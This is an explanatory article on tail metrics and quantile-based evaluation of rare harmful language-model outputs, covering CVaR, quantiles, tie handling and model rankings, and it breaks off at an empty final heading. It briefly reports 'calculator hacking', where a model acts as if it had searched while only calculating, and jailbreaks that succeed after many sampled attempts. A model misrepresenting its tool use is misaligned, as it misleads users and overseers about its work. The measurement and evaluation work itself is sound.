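# Tail Metrics and Quantile-Based Training for Rare Harmful AI Outputs

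## What does an average hide about rare harm?

Developers often summarise the safety of a language model, a computer program that writes text in reply to text, with an average, such as the share of test questions it handles badly or the mean score of its answers. Tail metrics describe only the worst cases. Quantile-based training applies a related idea while the model learns, using an objective that concentrates on a chosen part of the range of outcomes, such as the worst few per cent. Interest in both comes largely from the scale of use, because a popular model answers billions of requests, and a failure too rare to noticeably change an average can still reach thousands of people.

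### Prompts, outputs and harm scores

A model replies to a prompt, the text a person sends it, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt has a single fixed reply. Chat products normally pick the token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal one time and something quite different the next. A reply drawn at random in this way is called a sampled output.

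To do statistics on outputs, each one needs a harm score, which is a number that is higher for more harmful outputs. The scorer is the classifier, language model or person that assigns it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge model that gives one of five values between 0 and 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a GPT-5 model label the last reply in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of tools. Some behaviours can be scored without judgement. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied replies that run on far too long and waste computing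 resources, and used the number of tokens as the score.

Scoring errors distort the measured rate of harm more when the harm is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies to people in distress agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The same page compares measuring rare harm to screening for an uncommon disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful and a scorer correctly judges 99% of harmful outputs and 99% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 outputs, it will probably flag the one harmful case along with about 100 harmless ones. The measured rate of harm will then be about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

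Training also uses scores. A reward model is trained on human preferences to give higher scores to responses that people like better, so here the worst responses have the lowest scores. In its usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to raise its average score from a reward model, and a small share of very bad responses barely lowers that average.

### Two models with the same mean

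Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs. Model A scores 0.02 on each output. Model B scores 0 on 980 outputs and 1.0, the maximum, on the other 20. Both sets of scores add up to 20, so both means are 0.02.

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of cases falls. When the 1,000 scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the 95% quantile is roughly the 950th score and the 99% quantile roughly the 990th. The tail is the extreme part of the distribution, here the most harmful few per cent of cases. If the tail is the worst 1%, it holds ten outputs, which average 0.02 for model A, like any other ten of its outputs, and 1.0 for model B.

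| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% quantile (the median) | 0.02 | 0 |
| 95% quantile | 0.02 | 0 |
| 99% quantile | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Model B looks like the safer of the two by the median and even by the 95% quantile. Its failures are the worst 2% of its outputs, so they don't affect any quantile below that range.

Whether model B is more dangerous depends on what the scores represent. If harm scores were proportional to damage, fifty outputs at 0.02 would do as much damage as one output at 1.0, the two models would do equal damage in total, and the mean would be enough for anyone who cared only about the total. Harm scores rarely have this property. A score of 0.02 might represent a curt tone and 1.0 usable instructions for making a poison, and no number of curt replies is as harmful as a poisoning. A judge with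 a five-level scale ranks outputs by severity, but nobody has calibrated the distances between the levels against injuries. For some harms, the total is also irrelevant. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider high-stakes risks for which a single failure can be catastrophic, and ask how likely a deployed model is to produce even one.

### Rare failures in large numbers

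If each of *n* independent requests fails with probability *p*, the expected number of failures is *np*, and the probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A failure that occurs once in a million requests will happen about 1,000 times in a billion, but a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 99% chance of missing it (0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.99). A tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts.

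The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues imagine a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, for an average of one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have two or more and over a third have none. Over a week, the chance of at least one passes 99.9%.

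Real volumes are far larger than a million a day. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 18,000 times a week. The service has grown since then. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, reports that weekly users rose from 1 billion to 1.2 billion within two months. Growth on this scale also makes a clean test less reassuring for a developer. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompting technique meant to get round a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of attempts during an evaluation but works after perhaps a million attempts in real use.

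Some developers run tests much larger than 10,000 prompts. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a fresh one, which let them estimate how often the new model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, which is ample for some behaviours. One is what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate for GPT-5.4 in real traffic was 35.2 per 100,000, equivalent to 352,000 cases per billion replies. Even this method is not sensitive enough for rarer events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) sets its limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour at that limit would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A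 failure that happens once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

All of these calculations assume that the test and the deployment share a prompt distribution, the stated population of inputs over which someone measures a rate or a tail. A developer who tests on exam questions learns little about how often the model fails people in distress.

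### Unusual prompts and unlucky samples

A single failure rate can also conceal where the failures come from. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that this one fixed prompt produces the behaviour when the model is sampled repeatedly. The overall rate of harm is then an average of elicitation probabilities, in which each prompt counts according to how often people send it:

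rate of harm = Σ (share of prompt *x* in the prompt distribution) × (elicitation probability of *x*)

A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million triggers the failure every time and the others never do. It can also mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it. The expected number of failures is the same, but a tester would have to look for them differently. In the first case, running a thousand ordinary prompts a thousand times each will find nothing, and the tester needs a wider variety of prompts. In the second, any prompt will do if the tester samples it enough times. Greedy decoding gives the same reply to a prompt every time, so a test that uses it will miss failures that appear only in unlikely samples.

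Important kinds of prompts can be rare, as conversations about mental health show. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five with signs of suicidal thinking or intent and one with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share has held, 1.2 billion weekly users would still include 1.8 million such people.

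Random sampling finds so few of these conversations that OpenAI also tests on ones chosen for being difficult. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated scorer rated the updated GPT-5 as complying with the desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests, including the remaining 9% here, do not represent average traffic. A test like this can show that a model has improved, but not how many people receive a bad reply.

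Eshra and colleagues isolated the effect of prompts by using greedy decoding throughout, which gave each prompt one fixed reply and left the choice of prompt as the only source of randomness. They built an artificial prompt distribution from the vocabulary of a separate language model, and changing that model substantially changed the estimated probability of an extreme reply. They therefore present their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A rate of harm depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, so it has no definite meaning unless the distribution is stated.

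Angell and colleagues instead held the prompt fixed. They gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. On a single greedy try, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest rates of the five, 0.3% on the greedy try and 17.9% after 10,000 samples.

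Part of this rise could come from scoring errors. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that raised a false alarm once in 10,000 outputs would wrongly mark about 63% of the requests as having produced harm. False alarms at that rate would have pushed the figure for Olmo-3-7B well above 17.9%, so most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is probably real unless the judge errs much more often on one model's answers than on another's. The experiment tested requests that openly ask for something harmful, and there is less evidence on innocent prompts. Angell and colleagues measured flattery and fabrication on only 20 leading questions for each trait, because a typical safe prompt produces these traits too rarely to check their method against plain sampling.

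In practice, unusual prompts and unlucky samples are hard to separate. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each of the harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the target model, and then estimated the elicitation probability of every version. Rewording alone changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 0.19 for the worst of the 25 paraphrases. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but users phrase the same request in many ways, and a developer who had tested only the original wording would have judged the request practically safe.

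### Where tail measures came from

Insurers and banks faced a version of this problem long before language models, since both must hold money against rare, very large losses. Around 1990, Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, asked for a daily report on the bank's risks, and the methods his staff developed helped make value at risk (VaR) a standard measure in finance. VaR is a quantile, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a stated small probability over a set period. It doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point may be, so many risk managers prefer conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst stated share of cases.

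Researchers began applying tail measures to language models in the 2020s. The language-model studies of risk-sensitive evaluation and rare-event estimation that Eshra and colleagues cite all date from 2024 to 2026. A bank can largely take the measurement of its trading losses as given because its accounts record them in money. Researchers testing a language model have to choose a scorer and a set of prompts, and the tail of the harm scores depends on both.

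## Which numbers describe the worst cases?

Once a developer has chosen a scorer and a prompt distribution, the harm score of a randomly drawn output is a random variable, X. A tail metric summarizes the distribution of X in one number, so it always leaves something out. Models A and B are useful for checking what each metric leaves out, because they have the same mean score of 0.02 even though 2% of model B's outputs score the maximum of 1.0.

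### Exceedance probabilities and quantiles

The exceedance probability is the probability that a score passes a fixed threshold *t*:

exceedance probability at *t* = P(X > *t*)

Model B's exceedance probability is 0.02 at every threshold from 0 to just under 1. If the 20 bad outputs scored 0.6 instead of 1.0, the exceedance probability at 0.5 would stay the same, because it depends only on how many scores pass the threshold. On a coarse scale, it also depends on whether a score equal to the threshold counts. Angell and colleagues count a score of exactly 0.75 as harmful. If they counted only scores above 0.75, only the top level of their five-level scale would qualify.

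A quantile starts from a share of cases and gives a score:

q(*u*) = the smallest *x* for which P(X ≤ *x*) ≥ *u*

The 95% quantile of harm is at most *t* exactly when the probability that harm exceeds *t* is at most 5%. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) therefore treats a limit on a quantile as equivalent to a chance constraint, which is a cap on the probability that harm exceeds a threshold.

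Like an exceedance probability, a quantile can stay the same even when the largest losses grow many times over. Sarykalin and colleagues think this can be good or bad. Some option trades have a tiny chance of an enormous loss, which a quantile may not reflect at all. But where data on the extremes are poor, a measure that doesn't depend on them is more stable. People who test language models can face both problems at once, because the highest harm scores may include real catastrophes as well as the scorer's worst mistakes.

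### CVaR and the problem of ties

The worst-5% CVaR is the average score over the most harmful 5% of cases. For a general share *s*, it is the average of all the quantiles above the level 1 − *s*:

worst-*s* CVaR = (1/*s*) ∫ q(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 1 − *s* to 1

Model B's quantiles are 0 up to the 98% level and 1 beyond it. Its worst-5% CVaR is therefore (0.03 × 0 + 0.02 × 1)/0.05 = 0.4. Sorting the 1,000 scores gives the same answer, because the worst 50 are 20 ones and 30 zeros.

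Many papers define the worst-5% CVaR as the average of all scores at or above the 95% quantile. This shortcut matches the standard definition when scores vary continuously. But Model B's 95% quantile is 0, and all 1,000 of its scores are at or above 0, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives 0.02, a twentieth of the true value. Averaging only the scores strictly above the quantile gives 1.0, which is too high.

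The trouble comes from ties. At model B's 95% quantile, 980 outputs share the score 0, and only 30 of them belong in the worst 5%. Sarykalin and colleagues give a formula that splits such a tie. Write *q* for the quantile at level 1 − *s*. Then

worst-*s* CVaR = λ*q* + (1 − λ) × (average of the scores above *q*)

λ = (P(X ≤ *q*) − (1 − *s*)) / *s*

For model B, λ = (0.98 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.6, and the formula gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If no score lies above *q*, the CVaR is *q*. The split can also fall within a single case. With six equally likely losses, the worst 5/12 is two and a half losses, so the CVaR includes the two largest at full weight and the third largest at half weight.

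Banks met this problem because they often simulate losses as a finite list of scenarios. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the properties of CVaR for such distributions in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the average of the worst share of a sample converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows, with or without ties. The sample quantile may not converge. Model B's 98% quantile, for example, keeps flipping between 0 and 1 from sample to sample, even when the samples are large. In repeated samples of 1,000 outputs, the number of failures varies around 20, and the 980th-lowest score is 1 if a sample contains more than 20 failures and 0 otherwise.

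Harm scores contain many ties because yes-or-no labels and five-level judges allow only a few distinct values. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) assigns a score of zero whenever the model declines to respond, so a cautious model would have a very large number of responses tied at the lowest score. The paper's estimator weights each of the sorted scores individually and returns the correct 0.4 for model B.

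The shortcut still appears in recent work. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and defined its main measure as the average at or above the 95% quantile. Each model's tail figure is about four to eleven times its mean, so the results don't show the collapse that affects model B, though ties could still cause a smaller distortion. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026), which trains simulated robots and vehicles to avoid costly accidents, presents the shortcut and the integral as always equal. However, its algorithm estimates the CVaR of future costs by averaging quantiles from the tail, a method that handles ties.

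CVaR averages severity over the worst outputs, so two models can have the same CVaR even if one produces more severe outputs than the other. Suppose model C scores 0.4 on 50 of its 1,000 outputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean of 0.02 and worst-5% CVaR of 0.4 are the same as model B's, but unlike model B, it produces no outputs that score 1.0.

An average also depends on the distances between scores. If a developer changes the numbers attached to a judge's five levels but keeps their order, a quantile still falls on the same level, and an exceedance probability stays the same if the threshold moves with its level, but a CVaR can change a great deal. Abhishek and colleagues report the worst-5% CVaR on two scales, a combined harm score between 0 and 1 and a logarithmic version that spreads out the top of the range. The logarithm preserves the order of individual replies but reverses the order of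 two models whose CVaRs are very close. Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly worse than Qwen3-235B on the first scale (0.971 against 0.967) and slightly better on the second (3.868 against 3.895).

### Adding harms together

In the late 1990s Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet, and called a measure that meets them coherent. For a measure R applied to harm scores X and Y, the conditions are:

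- If X is never greater than Y, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
- R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y), a property called subadditivity.
- Multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies R by that number.
- Adding a constant to every score adds that constant to R.

Quantiles meet all of these except subadditivity. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 3% of conversations and leaks private data in a different 3%, and each failure scores 1. One team tests the medical advice and finds a 95% quantile of 0, because 97% of conversations score 0. A second team tests for leaks and also finds 0. But 6% of conversations contain one failure or the other, so the 95% quantile of the total score is 1, which is greater than the sum of the two separate quantiles.

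| Measure | Medical advice | Leaks | Sum of the two | Measure of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average at or above the 95% quantile | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Worst-5% CVaR | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 |

Acerbi and Tasche use an example of the same form, with two bonds that never default together. The middle row of the table shows that the shortcut for CVaR also fails subadditivity, so handling ties incorrectly can break this property as well as make the result inaccurate.

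CVaR passes because the worst-5% CVaR of X is the highest average X can have over any 5% of the cases, counting a fraction of a case where necessary. The CVaR of X + Y is the average total over the 5% of cases where that total is highest. Over those cases, the average of X can't be higher than X's worst-5% CVaR, and the same holds for Y. The average total is the sum of these two averages, so it can't be higher than the sum of the two CVaRs.

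This guarantee is useful when harm scores are added together, such as when a developer totals several kinds of harm in one conversation. The logarithmic score of Abhishek and colleagues is the sum of four parts, for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, so the CVaR of the total can't exceed the sum of the CVaRs of the parts.

Subadditivity does not prevent two sets of conversations from having a higher CVaR when pooled than either has alone. Suppose every English conversation scores 0.5, while 2.5% of French conversations score 1 and the rest score 0. Each language has a worst-5% CVaR of 0.5. If the two languages have equal traffic, the worst 5% of all conversations consists of the French failures (1.25% of the total) and English conversations (3.75%), so the pooled CVaR is 0.625. A developer who meets a CVaR limit in each language may therefore still exceed it overall.

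### Weights and maximums

The mean, the quantile and CVaR all belong to one family, known as distortion risk measures. Chen and colleagues define these as weighted averages of quantiles. When the weights form a smooth curve w(*u*), the formula is

R = ∫ q(*u*) w(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to 1

where the weights are never negative and add up to one. Equal weights on all quantiles give the mean. Equal weights on the top 5% of quantiles give the worst-5% CVaR, and putting all the weight at a single point gives a quantile. Intermediate choices are possible. Half the weight on the mean and half on the worst-5% CVaR gives model B a value of 0.21. A distortion risk measure is coherent if its weights never fall as the quantiles get worse. A single quantile breaks this rule, because the weight drops to zero for everything beyond it. The family makes the choice of weights explicit, but somebody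 still has to decide how much more a very harmful output should count than a mildly harmful one.

Early work on toxic language took a different route and looked at the worst of several samples. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, assembled 100,000 beginnings of sentences from the web and had language models continue each one 25 times. An automatic classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1. They reported the expected maximum,

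E[max(X₁, X₂, …, X*ₖ*)], with *k* = 25,

averaged over prompts, together with the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. On prompts that were not toxic themselves, GPT-2 had an expected maximum of 0.51 and produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time.

The expected maximum of *k* independent samples is also a distortion risk measure, with weights w(*u*) = *ku*ᵏ⁻¹. The top 5% of quantiles get 72% of the weight with 25 samples and over 99% with 100, so the expected maximum can rise with *k* even though the model stays the same. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, writing without a prompt, had an expected maximum of 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. The corresponding figures for model B would be about 0.40 and 0.87, while model A would stay at 0.02.

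Two expected maximums are thus comparable only when *k* is the same. Gehman and colleagues also tested ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. PPLM, which steers the text with a classifier as the model writes, had the lowest expected maximum on non-toxic prompts, 0.32, followed by further training on non-toxic text at 0.37. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, so they drew only 10 samples per prompt for it, against 25 for the other methods. Some or all of its lead may come from having fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation.

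The meaning of a maximum also depends on the scorer. The classifier in *RealToxicityPrompts* estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so the highest-scoring continuation is the one it rates most likely to be toxic, not necessarily the most harmful. A CVaR computed from such scores has the same limitation.

### Comparing whole distributions

A developer choosing between two models can avoid picking a single level or set of weights by comparing them at every level. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, do this with stochastic dominance, a tool from economics. They write it for scores where higher is better. For harm scores, where lower is better, the definitions become:

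- One model has first-order dominance over another if its quantile is no higher at every level *u*.
- It has second-order dominance if its worst-*s* CVaR is no higher for every share *s*.

If one model has first-order dominance over another, anyone who prefers less harm to more will favour the dominant model or be indifferent, whatever the distances between the scores. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, which is easier to achieve but guarantees this only for people who are also risk-averse. These people care at least as much about a rise in harm at the top of the scale as about an equal rise lower down.

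No pair among models A, B and C shows first-order dominance. Model A has a higher median than model B and a lower 99% quantile, for example. The CVaRs do produce an order:

| Share of cases | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Worst 2% | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Worst 5% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worst 10% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All cases (the mean) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

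Model A has second-order dominance over model C, which has it over model B. The table also shows that a CVaR means little unless its share is given, since model B's CVaR ranges from 1.0 to 0.02 depending on the share.

Often neither of two real models dominates the other, because dominance fails if their quantiles cross at even one level. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how badly it fails. For the first-order version, they square the gap between the two models' quantiles at each level, add up the squares, and find what fraction of the total comes from levels where the supposedly better model is worse. This violation ratio is 0 for full dominance and 1 for dominance in the other direction. Model A is worse than model B by 0.02 at 98% of levels and better by 0.98 at the other 2%, so its violation ratio is only 0.02, which is close to full first-order dominance. The ratio is this low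 because the gaps are squared, and squaring them reintroduces the dependence on distances between scores that full first-order dominance avoids.

### How quickly the tail thins out

None of these measures describes how severe harm might get beyond the worst cases in a sample. The tail index does, for quantities with no upper limit. For many such quantities, the exceedance probability at large thresholds roughly follows a power law:

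P(X > *x*) ≈ *C* × *x*⁻ᵃ

The exponent *a* is the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold halves the exceedance probability if *a* is 1 and cuts it to an eighth if *a* is 3. Some authors report 1/*a* instead, so that a higher number means a heavier tail.

The index determines how much a quantile understates the average severity beyond it. Far out in a power-law tail, CVaR is about *a*/(*a* − 1) times the quantile where the tail begins. The multiple is 1.5 when *a* is 3, and 11 when *a* is 1.1. When *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so no finite sample can give a meaningful estimate of CVaR. The index alone doesn't determine how common extreme cases are, because that also depends on *C*, so two models can have the same index while one fails a thousand times as often.

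A harm score between 0 and 1 can't follow a power law indefinitely, so the tail index is better suited to open-ended quantities such as financial damage. It also suits the reply lengths that Eshra and colleagues studied, up to the length at which the software cuts a reply off. Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as heavy-tailed, but a small constant inside their logarithm caps those scores, so the description can only apply below the cap.

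### Tails within prompts and tails across prompts

A test of a language model usually draws several samples for each of many prompts, so these metrics can be applied within a single prompt or across prompts. A single prompt can have its own tail. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) picked a jailbreak prompt for which the model's greedy reply passed both automatic filters and human inspection. Of 16 replies to the same prompt, 3 were harmful. If the elicitation probability is 3/16, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 16 new samples is 1 − (13/16)¹⁶, or about 96%.

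The example shows little more than that such prompts exist. Joshi and colleagues chose it to illustrate their argument and say that it isn't representative. Their figure also includes the greedy reply among the 16, which leaves 15 random draws. Three failures in 15 draws are compatible with an elicitation probability anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The captions of two of their summary tables describe values as simulated, so the counts by Angell and colleagues are better evidence of how common the pattern is.

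With many prompts, the result depends on which layer the tester averages first. Consider two sets of 100 prompts, where each reply scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. In the first set, every prompt produces a harmful reply in 0.1% of samples. In the second, one prompt does so in 10% of samples and the other 99 never do.

| Calculation | All prompts fail in 0.1% of samples | One prompt fails in 10% of samples |
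|---|---|---|
| Average over all replies | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Pool all replies, then take the worst-1% CVaR | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average within each prompt, then take the worst 1% of prompts | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Take the maximum of 25 replies to each prompt, then average over prompts | 0.025 | 0.009 |

The two sets have the same overall rate, and pooling the replies before looking at the tail doesn't separate them. Averaging within each prompt first reveals a hundredfold difference. The last calculation makes the first set look worse, because repeated sampling gives all 100 of its prompts a chance to fail, while the second set never has more than one failing prompt. *RealToxicityPrompts* and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test that draws 10 replies per prompt, use this order. It detects unlucky samples well, but the final average can hide a few terrible prompts.

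The right order depends on the question. A tester who wants to know how many harmful replies a service will produce can pool all the replies. A tester who is worried that people with a particular problem keep getting bad answers should average within each prompt and then look at the worst prompts. Chen and colleagues are more cautious and take the worst human rating among the candidate replies to each prompt before applying a tail measure across prompts.

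Combining several judges raises the same issue. Abhishek and colleagues use three language models as judges and merge their scores into one that falls between the average and the maximum. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, the merged score is about 0.78, compared with an average of 0.33. A single high score can therefore push a reply into the tail, whether it reflects a real problem the other judges missed or an error.

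Separating the layers requires sampling each prompt repeatedly. With one reply per prompt, the first set of 100 prompts has a 9.5% chance of producing at least one failure and the second has a 10% chance, so a tester could hardly tell the two sets apart.

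## Do worst-case numbers rank models differently from averages?

A tail metric is harder to estimate than a mean, so a developer who only wants to choose between models benefits from it only if it sometimes ranks them differently. This can happen, as with models A, B and C, but in the studies so far, real models rank nearly the same on both measures. The larger disagreements have mostly appeared when researchers scored severity instead of counting wins.

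### Flan-T5 and the win rate

Nitsure and colleagues made an early case for tail-based rankings in 2023. They compared twelve open models, including Vicuna, Alpaca and Flan-T5, on 5,000 instructions from the Mix-Instruct dataset. They used eight automatic metrics to compare each model's answer with a reference answer. To combine the metrics, they replaced each score with its percentile among the scores of all twelve models and took the geometric mean of the eight percentiles. This combined score measures how well an answer follows its instruction, so the tail contains poor answers, which are not necessarily harmful.

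They then computed the violation ratio for every pair of models, which measures how far one model falls short of dominating the other. Each model's overall figure is its average ratio against the other eleven. To test whether the gap between two models could be due to chance, they recomputed the figures on 1,000 random resamples of the data. They then ranked the models by how many of these tests each one won.

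The comparison ranking used the mean win rate, a common summary on public leaderboards. Flan-T5 was 6th of the twelve models by win rate but last by second-order dominance, the version that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. StableLM dropped from 8th to 11th, and no other model moved more than two places. ChatGPT, which judged the same answers in pairs, also ranked Flan-T5 near the bottom.

A win rate is not necessarily an average of scores, though. Nitsure and colleagues define it both as the share of other models with a lower mean score and as the share of prompts on which a model's answer is at least as good as every rival's. They don't specify which definition produced the published ranking, but they explain the result by saying that a win rate only counts wins, which fits the second definition. Such a count ignores how badly a model loses on any prompt, including ordinary ones.

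First-order dominance helps separate the two effects because it compares whole distributions without assuming risk aversion. It already ranks Flan-T5 11th, so five of the six places the model lost came from comparing distributions instead of counting wins. The tail mattered more when the researchers ranked the models on each metric separately and merged the eight rankings. Flan-T5 was then 5th by win rate, 8th by first-order dominance and 12th by second-order dominance.

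Their second experiment deals more directly with harm. Five models each wrote about 200,000 continuations of sentence beginnings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and an automatic scorer rated them for toxicity, insults, threats and similar qualities. First-order and second-order dominance ranked the models identically on the full set of prompts. Changing the text given to the scorer had a much larger effect. On the toxic prompts, Llama 2 70B ranked 4th of the five when the scorer was given only the continuation and 1st when it was also given the prompt, while MPT-30B went from 1st to 4th.

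### SHARP's eleven models

Abhishek and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they report the mean and the worst-5% CVaR of the same score. Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, rated replies to 901 socially sensitive prompts without knowing which model had written them. Two of the judges were also among the eleven models under test. The ratings produce four numbers between 0 and 1 for each reply, covering bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and factual unreliability. Leaving aside the small constant that caps the logarithm, two formulas combine them:

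H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

L = −log(1 − H)

H would be the probability of at least one kind of harm if the four numbers were independent probabilities, but Abhishek and colleagues present it only as a way of combining ratings. H gives bad replies similar scores near 1. A reply with 0.5 on all four dimensions has an H of 0.94, and one with 0.9 on all four has an H of 0.9999. L, which the paper calls cumulative log-risk, is 2.8 for the first reply and 9.2 for the second.

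| Model | Mean log-risk | Rank | Worst-5% CVaR (95% interval) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 2 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 4 | 3.87 (3.48–4.27) | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 5 | 3.90 (3.34–4.67) | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 6 | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) | 6 |
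| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 7 | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 8 | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 9 | 5.99 (5.28–6.88) | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 10 | 7.93 (6.65–9.33) | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 11 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 11 |

The rankings by mean and by CVaR are the same except that two neighbours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, swap places. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, is about 0.99. The swap may be due to chance, since the two models' means are almost equal and the intervals around their CVaRs overlap.

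This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim, that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. No pair in the table does so, because any two models whose CVaRs differ at least twofold have means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The paper also presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a "decision flip", in which the tail reverses a choice based on the mean, but these models rank 7th and 8th on both measures.

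Abhishek and colleagues also argue that CVaR separates the models more widely than the mean does. Its absolute range is wider, at 6.7 compared with 2.0 for the mean, but CVaR values are also larger overall. The ratio between the worst and best models is smaller for CVaR, at about 5 compared with nearly 14 for the mean.

The CVaR is also less precise than the mean, because the worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the width of the 95% interval is about 39% of the estimate for the CVaR and 15% of the estimate for the mean. Tests on the CVaR distinguished 44 of the 55 pairs of models, while paired tests on the scores for all 901 prompts distinguished 48.

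Other design choices affect the ranking at least as much as the choice between mean and CVaR. Changing the tail from the worst 5% to the worst 10% or 2.5% alters the ranking by the equivalent of one swap between neighbouring models. Leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge alters it by the equivalent of three swaps, although leaving out GPT-5.1 changes nothing. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar effect from rewording the judge's instructions. Across twelve wordings, the safest and least safe of six models kept their places, but some in between traded positions.

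Switching from the mean to the worst-5% CVaR changes the ranking of harms more than the ranking of models. Factual unreliability has the highest mean score of the four problems for all eleven models, but bias has the highest CVaR for nine of them. A developer with one of those nine models might therefore choose to fix bias first after looking at the tail. Part of the difference may come from the paper's scoring, however, because its bias formula multiplies the score by up to 1.5 when the bias is explicit or affects people who belong to several groups, and its unreliability formula has no such multiplier.

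### Tiers and tolerances

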